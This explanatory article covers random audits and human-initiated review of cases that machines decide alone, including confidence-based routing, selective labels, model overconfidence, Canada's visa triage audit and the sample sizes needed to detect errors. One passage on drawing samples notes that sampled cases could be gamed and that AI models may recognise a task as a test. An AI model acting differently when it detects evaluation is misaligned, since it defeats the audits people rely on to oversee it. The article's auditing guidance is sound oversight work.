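# Random audits and human-initiated review of cases decided by machine

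## Why confident machine decisions escape human review

Random audits and human-initiated review are two ways of checking decisions that a machine has made on its own. They are used in systems where software decides the cases on which it seems reliable and people decide the rest. Banks screen payments for fraud this way, and online platforms and exam boards use similar systems for posts and essays. This saves a great deal of labour, but people see only the cases the machine passes on, so they don't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A random audit sends human reviewers a random share of the cases the machine decided. Human-initiated review examines a case because a person asked for it, however confident the machine was.

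### How the cases get split

A router is the rule or model that decides whether the machine or a person settles a case. Most routers compare a confidence score with a threshold. The score may be the probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer, the percentage a language model gives when asked for its confidence, or the amount of agreement when the same model answers the same question several times. If the score is above the threshold, the machine's decision stands and the case is called an automated case; if it is below, a person decides and the case is called a deferred case. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a variant from fraud screening that uses two thresholds on one score. The system approves payments with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and leaves those in between to an analyst.

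In a hypothetical system with 100,000 cases a week, the router leaves 90,000 to the machine and defers 10,000 to people. In a normal week, the automated error rate, meaning the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, is 1%, or 900 decisions. Real splits can be just as lopsided. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system for placing kidneys from deceased donors. It resolved 93.5% of its test cases by explicit rules and deferred the other 6.5% to a more complex model, which stood in for human reviewers.

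The threshold depends on staffing as well as accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a language model backed by a queue of experts: defer a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of the congestion it adds. The threshold therefore drops as the queue fills, and the system accepts answers that it would have deferred when the queue was shorter. In one set of runs, a hundredfold rise in the cost of keeping a question waiting cut the share deferred from about 50% to 23%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. The threshold also depends on the operator's performance target. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can deploy AI agents, the share of Claude Opus 5's cases that went to review rose from 0.8% to 22.4% to 37.9% across three targets.

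A plain confidence threshold ignores how good the people are. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains the split with them in view. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early statement of the idea, compared it with rejection learning, in which the model passes on cases without regard to who receives them, and found the deferring model more accurate at each deferral rate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a procedure for training two functions from samples of an expert's decisions. One is a classifier $h$, which predicts the answer. The other is a rejector $r$, which equals 1 when the case goes to the expert and 0 when the machine keeps it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) writes the quantity that training should minimise as

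$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big]$$

Here $x$ is the case, $y$ the right answer and $m$ the expert's answer. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the machine's mistakes on cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on cases the machine passes on. The best rejector defers a case exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. If the machine has a 92% chance of being right, the rejector passes the case to an expert with a 95% chance but not to one with an 88% chance.

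Minimising this loss requires a data set with the right answer for every case. Once the system is running, right answers are available only for cases with $r = 1$, so nobody can compute the first term, which counts the machine's mistakes on the cases it decided itself.

### No label, no correction

Suppose a new style of invoice starts to arrive and the machine misreads it with 97% confidence. Because the confidence is so high, the router sends none of these invoices to a reviewer. No corrected answer enters the records, and nothing lowers the machine's confidence. This is a systematic error, a mistake with a common cause that recurs across similar cases, and it can continue for as long as the invoices keep coming.

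Saketos and colleagues measured how much harm this trap can do. They ran an algorithm that estimates the language model's accuracy at each confidence level from the expert reviews received so far, and treats the estimate as the truth when deciding which cases to defer to experts. If a level happens to look good after a handful of reviews, the algorithm stops deferring cases at that level, so no further reviews arrive to correct the estimate. On one set of mathematics questions, the excess cost over the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of the same set-up, and the runs that deferred least tended to do worst. Their remedy is to assume a low accuracy until enough reviews have come in. That works in their setting, where the model's accuracy at a given confidence level never changes. In a system where it does change, a later fall in accuracy would go unseen, because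 reviews stop once a level has passed.

Researchers call the general difficulty the selective labels problem, a term that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a microlending company that had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. When an AI system favoured an applicant whom the officers had refused, the company could not check whether the applicant would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a closely related problem, long known in medicine as verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong because doctors establish the true diagnosis only in the patients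 they selected for a definitive test. In all these examples, human choices determine which outcomes become known. With a router, the machine's own confidence determines this, so the labels are missing for the cases where the machine is most confident.

Retraining carries the gap into the next model. After four weeks, the system in the example holds 40,000 deferred cases with human answers and 360,000 automated cases with only the machine's answers. If the engineers leave out the automated cases, the next model gets no new evidence about nine-tenths of its work. If they include them and treat the machine's answers as correct, the next model learns the old mistakes. Pollack and colleagues describe the underlying problem in the kidney setting: past decisions record what was done, which may differ from what should have been done.

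Some information about unreviewed cases usually still comes in. Deng points out that in fraud screening, outcomes also arrive through disputes, chargebacks and investigations, though often late. These channels are also lopsided, because a fraudulent payment that the machine approved will probably produce a chargeback, but an honest payment that it blocked never goes through, so it can't be charged back.

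### Why the deferred cases are no guide

The cases people review don't show how often the machine is wrong on the cases it is confident enough to decide alone. Suppose reviewers compare their answers with the machine's provisional ones and find it wrong on 2,000 of the 10,000 deferred cases every week. The error rate on the automated cases could still be almost anything. If it doubled from 1% to 2%, the machine would make 900 more wrong decisions a week, and the reviewers' queue could look exactly as it did before.

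Deng proves this by describing two possible worlds that match on everything the operator can observe. Every automated decision whose outcome is still unknown is right in one world and wrong in the other. Because the records are identical, no calculation on them can distinguish the two worlds, so none can guarantee a limit on the current error rate without a further assumption. In the example, the machine's error rate over all 100,000 cases could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Nobody would believe the upper end, but rejecting it relies on the assumption that live cases nobody has looked at resemble the ones in the machine's original tests.

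The figures for human performance do not carry over either. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that the deferral method and the class balance in its training data affect the mix of cases that people receive. In its user study, participants with a lopsided mix were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their cases. An exploratory analysis suggested that one reason was that people became more likely to switch wrongly to a different answer after a long run of identical ones. Reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases therefore depends partly on the router that selected them.

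### Confidence that stays high while accuracy falls

The router defers cases when the machine's confidence is low, so it can miss errors when accuracy falls more than confidence does. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) found this pattern in image classifiers that were trained on broad categories, such as dog or fungus, and tested on kinds within those categories that were absent from training. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, accuracy dropped from 91.0% to 60.7% on the largest benchmark, while average confidence dropped only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Confidence fell further when the images themselves were degraded. At an equal loss of accuracy, it fell by an average of 17.3 points for degraded images and 9.9 points for unfamiliar kinds. These classifiers were trained from scratch. Pretraining reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

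However, visible damage to an image does not guarantee that a model's confidence will fall. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested models that classify satellite and aerial images under simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. That gain shrank to zero as the damage grew, and turned negative for the most overconfident models. A router relying on those confidence scores would still have deferred 10% of cases, but without improving accuracy on the rest.

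Language models also tend to be overconfident, to varying degrees. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all now superseded. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and they were most overconfident on hard tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Under the study's clean condition, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. If answers rated 90 or higher had been accepted without human review, nearly all would have been accepted, and about one in six of those would have been wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a more powerful configuration of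 the same model pick 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10%. Confidence scores can also be nearly useless for separating correct decisions from incorrect ones. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an automated pipeline for deciding appeals gave "high" confidence to 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its incorrect ones.

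The best recent models, however, may make few confident mistakes on some tasks. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to identify who had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the rate depends heavily on the model. Even a 0.3% rate would mean 300 confident mistakes a week for an operator with 100,000 weekly cases, and the operator would need labels from its own automated cases to know whether that rate holds there.

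Better signals and second models can each catch some confident errors without people, but both missed most of them when tested. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing 20% of answers to financial questions for review. Signals taken from the models' outputs caught 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, and probes that read the models' internal states caught 26–40%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language models the items on which one grading model had made its most confident errors. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%), compared with about 48% expected if their mistakes were independent. Some repeats may reflect items on which human raters themselves disagree, but a checker that shares the machine's confident errors is a poor way to find them.

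### Two ways into the automated cases

A random audit gives each automated case a known chance of going to a human reviewer. The audit rate is the share of automated cases sent to review. At a rate of 1%, the system in the example sends 900 of its 90,000 automated cases to reviewers each week, and they should expect to find about nine wrong decisions. Because cases are selected without regard to the machine's confidence, the error rate among the 900 estimates the error rate among all 90,000. If the automated error rate doubled, the expected count would rise to 18, though distinguishing a real rise from chance depends on sample size.

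*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust the threshold using such spot checks. The algorithm reviews every case below the threshold and each case above it with a small probability $\gamma$. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises by $(1-\gamma-\alpha)/\gamma$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the share of errors the operator will allow to escape review. An error found below the threshold lowers it by $\alpha$ steps. With $\gamma$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 5%, an error found above the threshold raises it by 94 steps, while one found below lowers it by a twentieth of a step. The upward move is so much larger because, at a 1% chance of review, each error found above the threshold represents about 100 that occurred.

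The share of errors that escape review provably stays within $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$ of the target, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the rate of spot checks, and $n$ is the expected number of errors. This holds however bad the confidence scores are, provided that the reviewers are always right. The bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ goes to zero, so there is no guarantee without spot checks.

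A random audit can estimate the error rate, but it corrects few of the errors. At a 1% audit rate, about 891 of the week's 900 wrong decisions stand, and the sample may miss a rare fault entirely. Human-initiated review catches some of these errors because people know things that neither the machine nor random selection takes into account. For example, an applicant knows that the income on file is wrong, or a teacher notices that a strong pupil's essay scored zero. A single request for review can correct one decision and also expose a systematic error behind thousands of others. However, these requests cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate, because people ask about decisions that hurt them and seldom about mistakes in their favour. If reviewers change 50 of 200 challenged decisions, the overturn rate is 25%, but the automated error rate could still be 1%.

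## Defining an error and drawing the sample

Anyone setting up a random audit has to decide what counts as an error, which cases can be drawn, and how to select them at random. A mistake in any of these decisions can make the estimate wrong no matter how many cases people review. Canada's visitor visa system is a useful example because it has included an audit since its launch and parts of the design are public.

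Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) started using the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India. Each applicant must meet the visa's requirements (eligibility) and be admissible, which mainly concerns security, criminal record and health. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how the system sorts applications. Rules written by visa officers identify the complex applications, which go to officers. Rules learned from past applications then sort the rest into three tiers. In Tier 1, the simplest, the system approves eligibility by itself. Officers decide eligibility in Tiers 2 and 3, and they check admissibility and make the final decision in every tier. The automated case is therefore the approval of eligibility, which is only one part of an application. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial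 Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government records, confidence is assigned to each learned rule and reflects how consistently the rule led to the same outcome in past applications.

### What counts as an error

A decision can be wrong in several ways. Suppose the machine finds a visitor eligible. The outcome is wrong if the visitor doesn't meet the requirements. If the visitor does meet them but the machine misread a bank balance, the outcome is right but the reason is wrong. The machine may also have broken a rule, for example by approving a file without a compulsory document. An audit that counts only wrong outcomes would miss these last two faults, though either could produce a wrong outcome in the next file.

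For several of its tools, the Canadian department defines an error as a disagreement with an officer. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), the department had a plan to verify that its tool for spouses' applications made the same decision that an officer would. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for work permits inside Canada describes the same test. The test is easy to apply, but the officer can be wrong. An audit will miss the error if the tool and the officer both accept a forged bank letter, and it will record an error that the tool didn't make if the officer wrongly rejects a sound application. The test also can't detect a bias that officers and the tool share. Nalbandian mentions another check, in which the department tracks adverse behaviour by visitors after they arrive. This compares approvals with later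 outcomes, but it takes time and provides no information about people who never received a visa.

The operator also has to decide which errors matter most. Immigration News Canada tells students in *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) that a mistake by a newer tool would probably send a routine application to an officer and delay it. The Canadian tools can approve applications but never refuse them, so the error to look for among the cases they decide is the approval of an ineligible applicant. An operator who also cares about needless delay has to take a separate sample of the cases deferred to officers.

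Applicants may care about delay much more than the department does. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment of the visitor visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Applicants wrote about weddings, job offers and, in one case, a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth.

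It helps to report serious errors separately. If one audit finds nine errors, one of them serious, and the next finds six, four of them serious, the overall rate has fallen while the machine has probably become more dangerous. Some harms also fall on particular groups. Immigration News Canada reports that the department plans to compare the study permit tool's error rates between demographic groups, which is only possible if the audit records each case's group.

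All of this should be in writing before the draw. Suppose reviewers find nine errors in 900 cases, and the operator then dismisses three of them as matters of judgement. The error rate drops from 1% to 0.67%, even though the machine hasn't changed. The written rules also need to cover cases that reviewers can't settle. If 18 of the other files lack the documents needed to judge them, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and leaving those files out of the count would hide that uncertainty.

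### Listing every automated case

A random sample drawn from the router's log of confidence scores would miss the cases that machines close without producing a score. For example, a fixed rule may approve a returning customer, or the system may copy its decision from an earlier duplicate. Some systems also approve a case by default when the model takes too long to respond.

An auditor who asked only for the records of the Canadian department's machine-learning tools would miss approvals made entirely by fixed rules. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists electronic travel authorizations, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. Rules written by officers approve some of these applications completely, including admissibility and the final decision. Similar rules for emergency travel from Ukraine ran inside the case management system. IRCC's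 *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* confirms that the department automates some whole approvals this way, without a separate tool.

Suppose that, in the system with 90,000 automated cases a week, a fixed rule closed 5,000 of them and made 500 of the week's 900 errors. An audit that sampled only the other 85,000 would estimate the error rate at about 0.5%, when the true rate is 1%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

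A simple count can show whether the audit list is missing cases. If 100,000 cases arrived, 10,000 went to people and none are still open, the list should have 90,000 entries. The number of arrivals should come from the system that receives the cases, since some may never have reached the router. Nalbandian reports that the Canadian department counts the applications in each tier every day to catch outages, and a similar count could also help check an audit list.

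Each entry on the list needs the case number, the time, the decision, the software version and how the case was closed. If someone later challenges a decision and wins, the original decision has to stay on the list. Otherwise the operator would remove known errors before measuring the error rate.

### Drawing by chance

Every case on the list needs a known chance of selection, and that chance has to be above zero. The chances can differ, for instance to look harder at a risky group, as long as the operator records them. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that case $i$ had of being selected, the estimated number of errors among all automated cases is

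$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum runs over the errors that reviewers found. Dividing $\hat{E}$ by the number of automated cases gives the estimated automated error rate.

Cases can differ in their chance of selection without anyone intending it. Suppose 16,000 automated cases arrive each weekday and 5,000 on each day of the weekend, and reviewers take 160 at random every day. A weekday case then has a 1% chance of selection, and a weekend case 3.2%. If the machine is wrong on 0.75% of weekday cases and 3% of weekend cases, it makes 600 errors during the week and 300 at the weekend, or 1% overall. Among the 1,120 cases they review, the reviewers should expect about 6 weekday errors and 9.6 weekend errors, an apparent error rate of 1.4%. The formula corrects this by counting each weekday error as 100 errors and each weekend error as 31.25, which gives an estimate of 900.

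The sample should be drawn after the machine's decisions are on record. If the operator knows beforehand which 900 cases reviewers will see, it can send those cases to a stronger model. The audit might then find an error rate of 0.1% while the other 89,100 cases stay at 1%. Sampled cases can also be handled differently by accident, for example if a selection marker in the case file becomes one of the model's inputs. Current AI models often identify a task as a possible test, which is another reason to draw the sample afterwards.

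The randomness has to be out of the operator's hands too. Taking every hundredth case gives the right share, but anyone can work out in advance which cases those will be. A random number generator doesn't solve the problem if the router's own team chooses its starting value, because the team could try several values and keep the sample that looks best. One procedure that deals with both problems is:

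1. At the end of the day, the operator freezes the list and gives the auditor a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry.
2. Someone outside the router's team produces a random number, for example by rolling dice in front of witnesses.
3. A program fixed in advance combines this number with each case number to give every case a value between 0 and 1. For a 1% audit, it selects the cases with values below 0.01.
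4. The auditor keeps the list, the random number and the program, so that another auditor can repeat the draw.

The auditor also has to check that every selected case comes back with a result. If the operator can quietly drop a few awkward files, the sample is no longer random.

This independence is unclear in the department's work permit tool for International Experience Canada, a programme for young people from partner countries. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, reviewers from Canada's foreign ministry asked the department to state more clearly who was responsible for auditing the tool. The department answered that a random sample would go to staff for full manual assessment twice a week, as part of the tool's own sorting system, and that its analytics centre would produce the statistics. The draw may well be fair, but the published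 summary doesn't describe the source of randomness or who controls it.

### Why the least confident automated cases are not enough

If the machine's confidence scores are any good, the automated cases with the lowest scores contain more errors than a random sample of the same size. Suppose cases are automated above a threshold of 90%, and reviewers check the 900 automated cases closest to it. These might contain perhaps 45 errors, compared with nine in a random sample. Checking them is therefore a better use of reviewers' time for an operator who only wants to correct as many errors as possible.

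A sample drawn only from cases near the threshold can't measure the overall error rate, for the same reason that the deferred cases can't. The other 89,100 cases had no chance of selection, so an error rate of 5% near the threshold doesn't show the rate among them. Invoices that the machine misreads with 97% confidence would never be sampled. The equivalent mistake in the Canadian system would be to check only the approvals made under the least reliable of the learned rules.

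Reviewing cases near the threshold helps an operator judge whether the threshold is in the right place. The operator can do this alongside the random draw, as long as the low-confidence cases remain eligible for that draw and the two sets of results stay separate.

### Review before or after the decision takes effect

The sample should be drawn after the machine decides, but it can be drawn before the decision takes effect. In the Canadian visitor visa audit, officers decide eligibility themselves for the selected applications before anyone issues a visa. This corrects the errors in the sample before they do harm, but it delays the people selected. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the department's system assessed the eligibility of simple files 87% faster, and an applicant whose file goes to full review loses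 at least some of that benefit.

Holding cases back also means drawing the sample case by case, because a payment can't wait for a list that the operator freezes at the end of the day. A separate service can receive each decision once it is recorded, make a random choice that the router can't predict, and either release the case or hold it for a reviewer. Even then, a hold may be impractical if customers expect an answer within seconds.

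Reviewing a decision after it takes effect delays nobody, and reviewers can use information that arrived later, such as a customer's complaint about a payment. By then, though, any mistake has already had its effect. A bank can refund a wrongly charged fee, but surgeons can't take back a kidney that went to the wrong patient. Holding cases for review before the decision takes effect makes most sense where mistakes are hard to undo and a short delay does little harm.

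The timing of a review can also change what the audit measures. A reviewer who knows how a case turned out may call a decision wrong even though it was reasonable given the information on file. An officer who holds a case and asks for another document has evidence the machine lacked. The definition of an error should therefore specify whether reviewers judge the decision on the information available to the machine or on everything known by the time of the review.

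### What Canada has published about its audit

The most detailed published figures come from Nalbandian. Every day, 10% of Tier 1 applications went to officers who didn't know that the system had already approved the applicants' eligibility. The department compared the two sets of decisions and aimed for 99% agreement. It met that target from the launch in 2018 until February 19, 2020.

This is good evidence that officers would have approved nearly everything the system approved. There is almost no other evidence, because officers had instructions not to reopen eligibility in the other Tier 1 applications unless something came up during their remaining checks. If agreement were exactly 99%, then for every 10,000 Tier 1 applications there would be about 10 disagreements among the 1,000 audited and about 90 more, undetected, among the other 9,000. Nalbandian doesn't give the number of applications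 reviewed or a breakdown by rule, so an outsider can't calculate the margin of error or tell whether one bad rule caused most of the disagreements.

The figures are also old. In January 2022 the department extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, adds that the department updated the models for China and India at that time and introduced a third for all other countries. In its May 2022 statement, the department said only that "a certain percentage" of automatic approvals went to full human review. The 2026 note gives neither the percentage nor any results.

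Other sources don't fill the gap. Das and colleagues found that the official assessment describes bias testing and a log of officers' overrides but repeatedly notes that many of the documents aren't public. In December 2023, an audit official told a parliamentary committee that the department had met the requirements for managing the quality of an automated tool, but this testimony was about compliance and didn't include an error rate (openparliament.ca, 2023). New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026) reports that no independent review has yet examined whether the visa sorting system produces uneven outcomes.

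## How many cases to review to detect a given error rate

Canada's visa audit aimed for a 99% agreement rate, which could come from 1 disagreement in 100 files or from 100 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 4.7% with the smaller sample, but only 1.2% with the larger one.

The number of cases to review depends on what the operator wants to learn. Finding out whether a type of error happens at all takes the fewest. Checking whether the error rate has passed a limit usually takes more, and measuring how often the machine is wrong usually takes the most, sometimes thousands.

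### Finding at least one error

If the automated error rate is $p$, a randomly drawn case has a chance of $1-p$ of being right. The chance that all $n$ cases in a sample are right is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 cases contains an error only 63% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the operator needs the smallest $n$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is no more than 0.05, which means

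$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a random audit needs 299 cases at an error rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. An error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many reviews. Raising the chance of detection to 99% adds far fewer, increasing the sample only from 299 to 459 at an error rate of 1%.

In the system with 90,000 automated cases a week, a 1% audit covers 900 of them. If the machine is wrong on 1% of cases, that sample is almost certain to contain an error. The chance drops to 59% at an error rate of 0.1%, and to about 9% at 0.01%, which still means nine wrong decisions a week.

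A small random sample is enough to detect failures when they are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers to check whether they understand work that AI largely did for them. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. When failures are rarer, the proposal uses warning signs as well as random selection to choose projects. For a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer would need more than 90 randomly chosen cases to have the same chance of finding an error.

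Finding one error is informative only if you would expect almost none. For example, a bank learns something important if it finds a single payment to a sanctioned account, but not if it finds one ordinary mistake in 299 cases, because it should expect about three at its normal error rate of 1%.

### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. The usual way to express what it does show is to find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Calling that rate $U$,

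$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

When $U$ is small, it is roughly $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$ and $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications, if they have treated more than 30 patients. If reviewers find no errors in 900 cases, the exact bound is 0.332% and the rule gives 0.333%. For 10 cases, the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

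The operator in the example could therefore find no errors in a week's 900 reviewed cases even if about 300 of the 90,000 decisions were wrong. The bound for any subgroup depends on how many of its cases were reviewed. If 90 of the 900 cases came from one region, the operator can only rule out an error rate above 3.3% there.

The calculation depends on conditions that are easy to break. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to software that flags AI-written text, where 2,995 human-written documents without a false alert would support a claim that the false alert rate is below 0.1%. The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, because using the results to decide when to stop requires a different method. The results also have to be independent, which they may not be if documents share an author. Finally, reviewers have to recognise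 the errors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes 59 clean reviews if reviewers catch every violation, but 119 if they miss half.

People also tend to treat the upper bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, about twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. The bound is this high because 167 patients are too few to show much about the risk, not because the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues combined the data with a prior belief centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% bound fell to 0.11%.

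Using the bound as an estimate can even make a danger look smaller. In one screening programme, a newborn girl was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using experts' judgement of the test gave about 5%. An operator comparing a machine with human staff makes the same mistake if it treats the 0.33% bound from a clean sample of 900 as the machine's actual error rate.

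A cleverer design can't avoid the need for large samples. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) studied how an auditor could show that a filter that selects documents for people to read, as in legal discovery, had missed few relevant ones. To show that a pool of $N_0$ unread documents contains fewer than $m$ relevant ones, any valid audit has to inspect on the order of $N_0/m$ documents from the pool. This holds even if the pool contains no relevant documents, the auditor chooses each document in light of earlier results, and people have read everything the filter selected. For an audit meant to show that 90,000 automated cases contain fewer than 90 errors, $N_0/m$ is 1,000. A simple random sample of just under 3,000 cases is enough if it contains no errors, so a better method could reduce the sample size only by a constant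 factor.

The guarantee that Gibbs and colleagues proved for their adjustable threshold is also weaker when errors are rare. With a 1% spot-check rate, it guarantees nothing until the expected number of errors exceeds 100.

### Estimating the error rate

If reviewers find errors in a share $p$ of $n$ cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For nine errors in 900 cases, the margin of error is 0.65 percentage points either way. With so few errors the formula is rough, and the exact interval runs from 0.46% to 1.9%. In the running example, that is between about 400 and 1,700 wrong decisions a week. This is precise enough to tell a minor problem from a disaster, but not to support a claim that the machine's error rate had fallen from 1.2% to 1%.

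Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number reviewed. Measuring an error rate of about 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 6,100 reviews, more than twenty times the 299 needed to find one error.

Reviewing a larger sample makes sense when the operator needs to know the error rate itself. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an automated pipeline to label 19,405 research publications, and a human reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the machine's labels. The study then multiplied one of the pipeline's main counts by 0.415 to allow for the errors, a correction it could not have calculated just by confirming that the pipeline made mistakes.

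A low error rate can also hide a serious failure when the machine is looking for something rare. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and an audit shows that undetected fraud makes up at most 0.5% of all payments. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that this result guarantees only that the machine caught at least half of the fraud. The operator has to consider this when choosing which rate to measure.

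### Telling an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one

Most operators know that the machine makes mistakes, have some idea how many they will tolerate, and want an alarm when the error rate gets too high. Suppose 1% is acceptable and 2% is not. The operator reviews $n$ cases and raises the alarm if the number of errors reaches a set threshold. The operator may raise the alarm when the rate is still 1%, or fail to raise it when the rate is 2%.

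A common choice is to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of catching the higher rate, which statisticians call 80% power. If $p_0$ is the acceptable rate and $p_1$ the unacceptable one, the approximate sample size is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%. With $p_0$ at 1% and $p_1$ at 2%, the numerator is $1.645 \times 0.0995 + 0.842 \times 0.14$, or 0.2815. Dividing by 0.01 and squaring gives 793, so the operator needs to review about 800 cases.

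The formula treats the error count as continuous, but reviewers can only find a whole number of errors. With 800 cases and an alarm at 13 errors, the exact binomial calculation gives a false alarm risk of 6.3% and power of 81%. Moving the alarm to 14 errors cuts the false alarm risk to 3.3% but lowers power to 73%. A sample of 905 with an alarm at 15 errors keeps the risks of a false alarm and a missed detection within their limits. The weekly sample of 900 in the running example nearly meets both limits, with a 4.1% false alarm risk and 79% power. These risks apply to a single test, so an operator who repeats it weekly should expect about two false alarms a year.

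The closer the two rates are, the more cases the audit needs. Separating 1% from 2% takes about 800 cases, while separating 1% from 1.5% under the same conditions takes about 2,800. Rarer errors also require more cases at the same ratio, with about 8,000 needed to separate 0.1% from 0.2%. A claim of "80% power" is therefore meaningless unless the operator also states the error rate that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting.

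### Why the percentage hardly matters

Audit rules often set a percentage of cases to review. Suppose two operators each review 2% of their automated cases, so that the small operator reviews 200 of 10,000 and the large one reviews 20,000 of a million. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the small operator has about an 18% chance of finding an error, and the large one is practically certain to find several. If the rate is 1%, the small operator can estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points and the large one to within 0.14. If both reviewed 900 cases instead, their margins of error would be almost the same, at 0.62 points for the small operator and 0.65 for the large one.

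The same issue came up in American election law, when Congress was considering bills that required hand counts in 2% to 10% of precincts. In *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007) calculated the chance of catching a miscount that affected 8% of precincts. A random sample of 60 precincts had at least a 99% chance, regardless of the total number of precincts. A 10% sample had less than a 60% chance in a district with 100 precincts, because it covered only 10 of them. In a district with 1,000 precincts, it covered 100 but was hardly more effective than a sample of 60. McCarthy and colleagues proposed basing the sample size on the margin of victory, since errors in a few precincts can change the result of a close race. For a router, the equivalent is to start with the error rate that would do unacceptable harm and calculate how many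 cases to review to detect it.

The size of the population does have some effect, because reviewers never draw the same case twice. In a population of $N$ cases, the margin of error shrinks by the finite population correction:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

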